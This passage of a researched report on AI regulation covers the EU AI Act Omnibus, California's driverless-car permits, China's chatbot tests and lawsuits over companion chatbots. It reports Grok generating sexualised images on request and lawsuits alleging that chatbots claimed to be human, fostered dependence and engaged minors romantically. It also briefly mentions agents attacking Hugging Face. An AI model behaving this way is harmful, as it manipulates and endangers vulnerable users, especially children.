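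The official reasons are true but incomplete. The standards were already behind schedule when the Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025, so their lateness alone does not explain why it changed its mind four months later. By then, national governments had also missed their August deadline, and political support for the companies' argument had grown.

The Commission also made the delay harder to pass by putting it in a bill with many other changes. Caroli notes that a separate amendment of the dates could have passed in as little as a couple of months. Instead, the law was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that their less careful rivals had not.

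### What the Omnibus changed

The rules for systems on the Annex III list, such as the CV tool, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The delay also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. The high-risk rules cover a system that is already on sale when they take effect only if its developer significantly changes the design after that date. The European Union clarified that selling one unit before the date exempts later units of the same type and model. If the CV company made its first sale on 1 December 2027, it could then sell the same tool to a thousand more private employers without complying. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warns that some sensitive systems could stay outside the law permanently. Most software needs regular updates,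 so few exemptions are likely to last that long. But the rule gives developers a reason to put off major improvements, including ones that would make a tool fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The Omnibus made several other changes:

- **Public register.** A developer that considers its Annex III system not to be high-risk must still register it, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons.
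- **Machinery.** AI in industrial machines moves from the Act's main rules to machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements there by August 2028.
- **Smaller companies.** Firms with fewer than 750 employees can use simpler documentation and face lower maximum fines. For a firm with 600 employees and €100 million in turnover, the maximum for breaking the high-risk rules falls from €15 million to €3 million.
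- **Staff training.** Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI. Previously they had to ensure, as far as they could, that it was sufficient.
- **Sensitive data.** More companies may use data on ethnicity or health to find and correct bias, if no other data would do and they delete the data afterwards.

Nine rights groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now, call the result deregulation. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a summary of their joint analysis, criticises the EU for reopening the law without a proper impact assessment and before some of its most important safeguards applied. The groups fear that companies will learn to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

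They are right that the delay harms people. Until the end of 2027, a developer can sell a biased CV-screening tool without having checked it for bias, although discrimination and data protection law still apply. Their criticism of the register is also convincing, because outsiders can no longer read why a company considers itself exempt. Their argument about machinery is less convincing. They worry about AI that sets the pace of work or monitors staff, but Annex III separately lists managing workers, so such systems may still be high-risk.

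The groups also dislike the clause on sensitive data because they fear it will normalize the use of such data in AI. Yet New York's audits were often unreliable because data on race and sex were missing. The conditions on deletion and access seem a reasonable compromise if authorities enforce them. The CV tool's developer will still have to do almost everything the 2024 Act required, but later, so "deregulation" describes the change in timetable better than the change in content. Colorado, by contrast, repealed its duty to prevent discrimination.

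### The ban on sexual-image generators

The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The AI Act had no specific ban on such images, so in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

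The Commission's November proposal predated the scandal and did not include a ban, so lawmakers added one. The final text doesn't name Grok, but it refers to the "widespread use" of AI systems that produce such material. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned two kinds of system:

1. Systems whose purpose is to make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material.
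2. Systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, without major technical changes, because the developer has not built in reasonable safeguards.

The first covers "nudify" apps. The second would probably have covered Grok, which was built for general use but produced the images on request. Developers can still make image generators if they take adequate precautions, such as filtering requests and fixing known ways around the filter. The ban excludes cartoons and images made with the person's explicit consent. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

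A business that uses a system to make such images also breaks the Act. However, the Act does not cover purely personal use, so criminal law would apply instead to a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate.

The ban took effect within a year of the scandal, though too late to protect the victims in January. The rules for CV software will take effect more than three years after the Act entered into force. The ban was easier to write because everyone could see the harm, almost nobody defended it, and lawmakers did not need a technical standard to describe it. This fits Dickinson's argument that legislators do better with harms they already understand.

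### Whether regulation slows innovation

Supporters of the delay argued partly that the rules would cost too much and hold back European companies. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these are 5 to 9 per cent of the system's cost. Users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

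The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of much technology regulation, estimated that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost a fifth. It said a firm with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Researchers at CEPS, which had led the Commission's supporting study, responded that the Center had misused their figures. They said the highest costs applied only to companies that had none of the required precautions in place, and they expected only about a tenth of AI systems to be high-risk.

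Much of the dispute is about the quality management system, the set of written procedures a developer needs for testing, data and complaints. The supporting study estimated that creating one from nothing costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it costs about €71,000 a year. For a start-up with €1 million in annual revenue, the initial cost is 19 to 33 per cent of that revenue, so the Commission's average can be reasonable for the industry as a whole and still badly understate the burden on a new firm. To reduce this burden, the Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified system.

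These figures are all forecasts of spending, and none shows whether companies would invent less. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) measured that more directly. It compared the patents of French firms on either side of 50 employees, the size at which firms take on many extra duties, such as setting up a works council. Firms just below the threshold were less likely to innovate, and their innovation responded less to growth in demand for their products, presumably because expanding would have brought the extra duties. Using a model of the whole economy, the paper estimated that the rules reduced innovation by between 5 and 6 per cent, mainly in minor improvements rather than radical inventions.

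The study is good evidence that regulation can discourage innovation, but its result does not transfer easily to the AI Act. The French firms could avoid the duties by staying small, whereas the CV company has the same core duties with 10 employees as with 10,000. The Omnibus does create a weaker incentive to stay small, because a firm that outgrows the 750-employee limit loses its lower fines and simpler paperwork. The study measures patents and growth, but not what workers gained from the rules.

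The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is a closer comparison because it regulates software. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law led about a third of apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. It is hard to know what would have happened without the law, because it affected developers everywhere who had European users and so left no unaffected part of the store for comparison. Some of the lost apps may also have depended on misusing data, in which case their removal was part of the law's purpose.

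*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared European start-ups with American ones. After the GDPR took effect, the number of European deals fell by 17.6 per cent relative to the American trend, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent. These are large effects, but the data ended about four months later, so some investors may only have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

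Together, the studies make it very likely that the AI Act will reduce innovation to some extent, and they suggest that new and small firms will lose most. None of them puts a value on the harm that regulation prevents. If compliance costs €14,500 for a CV tool that scores 100,000 applicants, it costs about 15 cents per applicant. That is cheap if the checks prevent even a modest number of unfair rejections, but nobody has measured whether they prevent any.

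No one can yet measure how the high-risk rules affect innovation, because they have never applied. Recent evidence on the Act consists mostly of surveys. In one that Amazon's cloud business commissioned in 2025, about two thirds of European companies said they had trouble understanding their duties under the Act. Amazon had an interest in the answer, and companies can be confused about their duties without innovating less. The confusion is still a real burden, and the delay does not remove it.

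### More time for the same rules

Companies got less than they had asked for. The two-year pause requested in their letter would have delayed the rules for the Annex III list until August 2028, and the rules for general-purpose models went ahead on schedule. Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, had refused to sign the letter because he thought a pause did not go far enough and wanted the EU to change the rules themselves. The change for machinery gives industrial firms part of what they wanted, but makers of medical devices remain under the Act's main rules.

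The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also thinks the problem is the content of the rules, and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Omnibus mostly provided more time. The same standards are supposed to work for health care, policing and education, but a standard that suits one may mean little in another. Few outside assessors are qualified under several EU laws at once. The Act also offers *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies test products under an authority's supervision. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith are safe from fines but remain liable for any harm, so Raposo expects few to volunteer. The Omnibus postponed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year but did not change the terms on fines and liability.

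Raposo adds that uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers and money to cope with it. This is a better argument for simpler rules than the claim that Europe must choose between rights and innovation, because a small developer and a rejected applicant would both benefit from a clear test for bias. Raposo somewhat understates what changed, however, since the simplified procedures for smaller firms address a real cost.

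The Commission's original proposal would have tied the starting date to when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the Annex III list. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but apply even if the standards aren't ready. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to either enforce rules that companies find unclear or postpone them a second time. The CV company has a reason to wait again, because firms that waited in 2026 were better off than those that prepared.

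## Driverless cars in California: operating only with a permit

A company needs permission from two state agencies to run driverless taxis in California, whereas a company that makes hiring software in the EU can usually certify its own product. Either California agency can later withdraw its permission. Cruise lost its permission in 2023, and Waymo lost part of its own in November 2026.

### Three agencies and four stages

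| Agency | What it decides | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Whether driverless cars may use public roads, and where | Grant, restrict, suspend or revoke permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Whether a company may carry passengers and charge them | Grant or revoke its own permits; fine companies |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Whether vehicles anywhere in the country have safety defects | Demand crash reports, order recalls, fine companies |

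NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, so the permit system is the state's. A company goes through it in four stages:

1. **Testing with a safety driver.** Someone sits at the wheel, ready to take over. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, counted about 50 companies with this permit.
2. **Driverless testing.** The DMV limits the cars to a particular area and conditions. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that under rules adopted in April 2026, ordinary cars must log 50,000 test miles to reach the next phase.
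3. **Deployment.** The DMV lets the company offer its driverless cars to the public.
4. **Paid rides.** The company needs a separate permit from the CPUC, which it can get only if it holds the DMV's.

A permit can limit a company's service at first. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), charge for driverless rides on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo expand. San Francisco had wanted the companies to meet safety requirements first, according to its *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

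The DMV now has forms for reporting collisions, hard braking, system failures, immobilised cars and miles travelled (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Testing*). Before the 2026 rules, SFMTA noted that companies had to report every crash to the DMV while testing but not under a deployment permit, even though they then had more cars on the road. The law firm Covington (2026) adds that the new rules give more weight to the *safety case*, a company's documented argument that its cars are safe enough.

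Police can now notify the DMV when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, safety engineer Philip Koopman says a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. The record of violations could matter more, because the DMV can use it when reviewing a company's permit.

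The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. The company may ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but its cars stay off the road in the meantime. Under California's law on frontier models, by contrast, the attorney general must sue and win before a developer incurs any penalty.

### What Cruise told its regulators

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes a crash in San Francisco at about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman on a crossing and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

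Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over instead of staying put. A map error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

The first collision was largely the human driver's fault, but the dragging was a failure of Cruise's software. The next day, Cruise told all three regulators about the collision but left out the dragging.

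| Regulator | What Cruise said or showed on 3 October | When the regulator got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Video that, according to the DMV, ended at the first stop | 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call saying the car had stopped at once and contacted remote staff | 19 October |
| NHTSA | A video call in which the dragging did not play, then a written report that omitted it | 3 October, but Cruise did not correct the report |

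The DMV found out about the dragging from another government agency. Having several regulators with overlapping powers exposed the omission in this case, though such overlap can look wasteful.

Cruise later published an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October. The firm found that staff had played or tried to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. It also found that poor internet connections had probably stopped some officials from seeing the video properly. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive.

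That conclusion concerns the meetings and is hard to extend to the written report. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The CPUC did not need to prove intent. CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that leaving out essential facts can be enough to break its rule against misleading the commission. Such a rule is useful in any disclosure law because a regulator can rarely prove what a company's staff were thinking.

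### What the silence cost

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and left Cruise free to test with safety drivers. The suspension also halted Cruise's permission from the CPUC. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Fortune (2024).

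The fines came later and were small:

| Authority | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1,500,000 |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,112,500** |

Cruise had first offered the CPUC $75,000. The final sum was $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. Claims Journal (2024) calls this the maximum, which it was under the rule for passenger carriers, but the commission's order had also cited a provision for public utilities that allows up to $100,000 per offence. SFist (2024) reports that Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million and that the state rejected calls for an independent investigation.

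NHTSA added at least two years of closer supervision of Cruise, with quarterly meetings and reports on software updates and traffic violations. But on 10 December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business. By then, Cruise had laid off about a quarter of its staff, and its chief executive had left. Michigan Public's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024) reports that Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016 and less than $500 million in revenue.

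GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the whole collapse can't be attributed to a few omitted sentences. The DMV might also have suspended Cruise for the dragging alone. But Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound", and GM (2025) recorded $0.5 billion in charges for ending the business. If withholding information was responsible for only 1 per cent of those charges, it cost $5 million, more than twice the fines combined.

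A permit system gives companies a reason to hide failures, because they could lose their permits by reporting them. Suppose an honest report would lead to a short suspension costing $50 million, while getting caught hiding the failure would cost $500 million. Hiding it would be cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught were below 10 per cent. Regulators can weaken this incentive by collecting video and data automatically, and by treating companies that report promptly more leniently.

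### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones in California, and the state restricted its operations for the first time. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) mentions a June recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles, followed by software changes. In such a recall, the company formally admits a safety defect, which it can often fix with a software update while keeping the cars on the road.

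The fixes did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco (Long Beach Post, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the construction-zone incident involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

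On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, in an order it made public on 17 November. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both deployment and driverless testing. Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist in the car, and its taxis still use city streets. To regain freeway access, Waymo must show that it has corrected the problem.

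Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else it had offered them, namely Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The Technopolis News headline *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) is wrong, because California has no power over roads in other states. But the cars in Phoenix run the same software, so a regulator's finding in one state can be hard to ignore in another. Later in November, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two more safety recalls on the same day and did not yet have a fix for one of them.

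The DMV acted six days after the Route 101 incident, before anyone was hurt. It could remove one type of road from the permit and leave the rest, so acting early was much less disruptive than a full suspension would have been.

### What 82 per cent fewer injury crashes can show

In an analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo found that its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. It covered more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo makes this kind of comparison in four steps:

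1. It counts the crashes in which someone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. Companies must report such crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the count.
2. It divides the count by the miles its cars drove without a human at the wheel.
3. It estimates a human crash rate for the same cities from police records and traffic data.
4. It adjusts the human rate for where its cars mostly drive, and for crashes that people never report to the police.

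Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes for every 1,000 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The adjustments involve judgment, and Waymo has an interest in the result, but the gap is too large for these to account for it. If the police heard about only 680 of the 1,000 human crashes, and no correction were made for the rest, Waymo's 180 would still be about 74 per cent fewer.

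The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars, so the result does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, careful driver in a new car. It also shows little about deaths. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving over this distance would lead to about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison.

Even a very good average is not enough to decide whether a specific failure should stop operations. Freeway rides were new and available in only a few areas, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets. An excellent record there is weak evidence of how safely the cars handle roadworks on a freeway, where traffic moves much faster.

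Suppose human drivers would have 10 injury crashes in a year of freeway driving, and Waymo's cars have 4, not counting those in closed construction zones. Suppose also that Waymo's cars enter such zones 20 times. If one entry in 20 injures somebody, Waymo's total is 5, and a ban that put human drivers in their place would increase injury crashes. If one entry in two does, the total is 14, and the ban would reduce them. We cannot tell from the 82 per cent figure which case is closer to the truth, and the DMV could not safely wait to find out.

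The DMV also had reason to think the failure would recur. Three cars entered the same closure, and similar incidents had continued after an earlier fix. When one car misreads a road sign, others with the same software may misread it too, which is less likely among human drivers. The people most at risk were construction workers, who had not chosen to ride in a Waymo and did not benefit from its good average safety record.

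The ban therefore seems justified as a temporary measure. If it lasts for years after Waymo fixes the problem, it could cause more injuries than it prevents, because many passengers will travel with human drivers instead. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the new rules the most significant update since the DMV first allowed driverless testing in 2018. Regulators who revise their rules that slowly could easily leave a restriction in place too long.

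### What carries over to general AI models

No American or European law requires a company to get permission before it releases a general AI model. The US government tests frontier models before release only if developers agree, and the EU can withdraw a model only once EU rules apply to that model.

Permits work for cars partly because a car has one task, and everyone roughly agrees on what counts as doing it badly. People use the same general-purpose AI model to write poems, diagnose illnesses and operate other software. No single benchmark covers all these uses as the human crash rate does for driving, so a regulator would have to set a separate standard for each danger.

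Testing is also less informative for AI models than for cars. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in a million. A trial of 50,000 conversations, matching California's 50,000 miles, has about a 5 per cent chance of revealing the problem. If the public has 100 million conversations a day, about 100 of them will include dangerous help. Some users will also deliberately look for the weakness, whereas few passengers try to make a driverless taxi hit someone.

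The DMV could confine Waymo to city streets. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be to restrict what it can do, for instance by cutting off its internet access, or who can use it. Like an order to withdraw a model, these limits would not affect downloaded copies.

A permit for models could still follow California's stages. The developer might first use a model internally, then offer it to a few customers, then to the public, and finally publish its weights. The last step would need separate approval because nobody can reverse it. The authority could require permits only for models with dangerous abilities, which would spare small developers. The duty of candour would be the easiest part to apply to AI. A law could make misleading the regulator a reason to suspend a product, whatever the product does, and Cruise's example suggests that the threat of suspension would deter large companies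 more than a $1 million fine.

Permits can also keep out new competitors, as Stigler observed of American airlines. The CPUC's *Monthly Activity Report* (2024) listed only five autonomous-vehicle permits in June 2024. The cost of the technology probably explains much of that, but the frontier-model industry also has few leading companies, and all of them would gain if a permit requirement kept others out.

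### China's registration of chatbots

China has the nearest equivalent of a permit for general AI models. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company tests its model and applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The local office can run its own tests before the national office decides.

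A technical standard from 2024, which became a national standard in 2025, sets the pass marks:

| Test | Size of question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | At least 2,000, covering 31 risks | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does it refuse questions it should refuse? | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer questions it should answer? | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

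The system also enforces political censorship. The list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", including subverting state power and damaging the country's image. It also covers risks that would concern regulators anywhere, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and the promotion of terrorism. To pass, a chatbot must answer some questions about China's political system and history in ways that officials will accept, so a developer cannot simply make it avoid politics.

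The method does not depend on those values. Another country could use question banks and pass marks to test whether a model helps people make weapons, and the limit on refusals sensibly stops developers from passing with a useless product. But an authority that can block a chatbot for its answers can also use that power against opinions it dislikes. An American version would face a much stronger form of the free-speech challenge that xAI brought in Colorado, unless it covered only narrowly defined dangers and let companies appeal to a court.

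China's regulator reported 302 registered services by the end of 2024, so requiring approval before launch does not necessarily halt an industry. It is less clear how much safety the tests provide. A model can pass even if 100 of 1,000 answers are unacceptable, and a developer that knows the test categories can train for them. The questions mainly test what a chatbot says, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did damage through their actions. The measures also exempt models not offered to the public, so OpenAI would not have had to register the models it was testing.

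## Companion chatbots: lawsuits and child-safety laws

A *companion chatbot* is an AI system that people talk to for company. It often plays a character, remembers the user and expresses affection. American companies did not need a permit to offer these products to children, and until November 2025 no state had a law in force written specifically for companion chatbots. The strongest early pressure came from parents who sued after a child had died. Their lawsuits test how well liability works as regulation.

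### What a family has to prove

A family usually sues for negligence, product liability or both. To prove negligence, the family must show that the company owed the user a duty of care, took too little care, and thereby caused a harm the law compensates. Product liability focuses more on the product than on the company's conduct. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* explains that manufacturers may be strictly liable for unsafe products as well as for negligence. A product can be defective because a safer design was available or because it lacked an adequate warning.

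Suppose a 13-year-old girl tells a chatbot that she has stopped eating, the chatbot praises her, and she ends up in hospital. In a negligence claim, her lawyers would ask whether a careful company would have tested for such conversations. In a design claim, they would try to show that the company could have built a chatbot that recognised the danger and urged her to get help.

Causation is often the hardest part to prove. The family has to show that the harm probably would not have happened without the company's failure, and that it was a foreseeable result. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else liable for a suicide, because they often treated it as the person's own act, which broke the chain of causation.

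The standard of proof can also let a company avoid paying for harm it caused. Suppose using a chatbot raises the yearly rate of a certain psychological injury among teenagers from 20 to 30 in 100,000. The chatbot then causes a third of the injuries among its users. But if statistics were the only evidence, each family could show only a 33 per cent chance that the chatbot caused the injury, and every family would lose. Chatbot cases usually have better evidence, because the company keeps a record of the conversations.

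### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. She also sued Google and the two founders of Character Technologies, who had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving to start the company.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises her allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children of 12. He talked mainly to characters based on a television series, and these conversations became romantic and sexual. He also talked to a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Many characters insisted they were real people. Within a few months he had withdrawn from his family and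 left his basketball team. His actual therapist did not know about the app and thought social media was the problem.

The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech and that the app is not a product. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue.

| Question | Ruling | What remained to be decided |
|---|---|---|
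| Are a chatbot's words protected speech? | The judge was "not prepared" to say so "at this stage" | The question itself |
| Is the app a product? | Yes, for defects in the app, but not for the ideas or expressions in it | Which alleged defects are really about design |
| Did the company owe a duty of care? | Yes, on the facts alleged, because it released an app with a foreseeable risk that it could control | Whether it took too little care |
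| Should it have warned parents? | The claim could continue | Whether a warning would have changed what happened |
| Can Google be liable? | Possibly, for supplying a component of the app and for helping its maker | What Google actually supplied and knew |

The judge dismissed only the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google said it strongly disagreed with the ruling and had not created, designed or managed the app.

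As the Free Speech Center notes, the judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not yet convinced that the chatbot's output was speech. News reports often overstated the ruling as a decision that chatbots have no free-speech rights.

The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the judge was plainly wrong to doubt that a chatbot's output is speech. He argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that stringing words together is what speech means, so the only open question is who is speaking. The free-speech group FIRE adds in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. For example, courts have rejected lawsuits that blamed songs and films for a death.

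Goldman is probably right that the output is speech, but that would not necessarily have ended the case. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to take his own life and rejected her argument that the First Amendment protected her words. A chatbot's replies to one child, night after night, are more like her messages than like a song written for everyone. The comparison is imperfect, because no person at the company chose the chatbot's words.

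Goldman's second objection is that nobody can separate defects in the app from the ideas in it, because describing the defect means describing what the app expresses. This is convincing for some of Garcia's complaints, such as the one about characters claiming to be human. It is less convincing for others, because a company can check ages or give parents a way to report a problem without changing what any character says to adults.

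Goldman also wrote that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking them. A month after the ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That decision concerned sexual material and doesn't cover every chatbot, but the First Amendment no longer bars all age-check requirements.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with several others, and did not publish the terms. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court dismissed the case in October. No jury therefore decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court considered the speech question. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but do not have to. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety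 2026* (2026) treats the ruling as part of a trend that began with lawsuits over social media design, such as endless scrolling and missing parental controls.

### The Raine case against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court that August. They allege that OpenAI designed the model to please users and encourage dependence, shortened its safety testing to release it sooner, and did not intervene although its systems had flagged hundreds of his messages. In October they also alleged that OpenAI had earlier relaxed the model's instructions on self-harm so that the model would continue such conversations instead of refusing.

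OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use, which require parental consent for minors. By the end of 2025, no court had ruled on these arguments, and seven more lawsuits had alleged that ChatGPT contributed to deaths or psychological harm.

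The terms-of-use argument seems weak, since OpenAI knew that many teenagers used ChatGPT but did not check users' ages. The causation argument is more serious. A jury would have to decide whether ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help shows that the safeguards worked, or whether ChatGPT was defective because it continued the conversation after giving that advice.

Raine's case could matter more to the industry than Garcia's. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so a ruling against its design would affect many products besides companion apps. OpenAI's size has also let it raise far more money than Character.AI could, so it is much more likely to be able to pay a judgment.

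### Why safety conflicts with engagement

Companies have a commercial reason to keep people talking, because longer conversations bring in more advertising, retain more subscribers and produce more training data. Age checks, reminders to take a break and refusals interrupt these conversations. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbots whose memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

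For companion apps, the incentive is more complicated because every conversation adds to computing costs (PYMNTS, *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship*, 2026). According to the chief executive's court declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It began showing advertisements in mid-2025 and selling extras inside the app in early 2026.

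Cheaper computing strengthens a company's incentive to keep users talking. Suppose an hour of chat brings in 2 cents of advertising revenue and costs 3 cents of computing. The company loses a cent an hour, so a reminder that ends the conversation saves it money. If the computing cost falls to half a cent, the company earns 1.5 cents an hour, and the same reminder reduces its profit. Even a company that loses money on each hour may want long conversations if it hopes to impress investors with them.

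On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which could leave ChatGPT's heaviest users with the least protection.

### What companies changed

| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI added crisis-line messages and a notice after an hour of use | Garcia sued |
| August 2025 | Meta told its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | Reuters published internal rules allowing romantic chats with children, and a senator opened an inquiry |
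| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls | The Raines had sued a month earlier |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Several families had sued, federal regulators had asked questions, and California had passed a law |

The companies made these changes before a court had found anyone liable or a law had taken effect, so the threat of lawsuits and bad publicity seems to have been enough to prompt them. The timing does not prove what caused each change, though, and companies usually work on such features for some time before announcing them.

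Character.AI's last change went further than any American law required. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes a statement in which the company called its steps "extraordinary" and in many respects more conservative than its peers'. The company took these steps about a year after Garcia sued and three years after it launched the app.

### California's SB 243

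Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Customer-service bots and characters in video games that discuss only the game are outside it. A company that runs a companion chatbot has these main duties:

1. **Disclosure.** It must tell users clearly that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise.
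2. **Crisis protocol.** It must have a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users at risk to a crisis service. It must publish the procedure on its website.
3. **Protection of minors.** If it knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI and, by default, give a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or urging them to engage in sexual conduct.
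4. **Reporting.** From July 2027, it must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often it referred users to crisis services.

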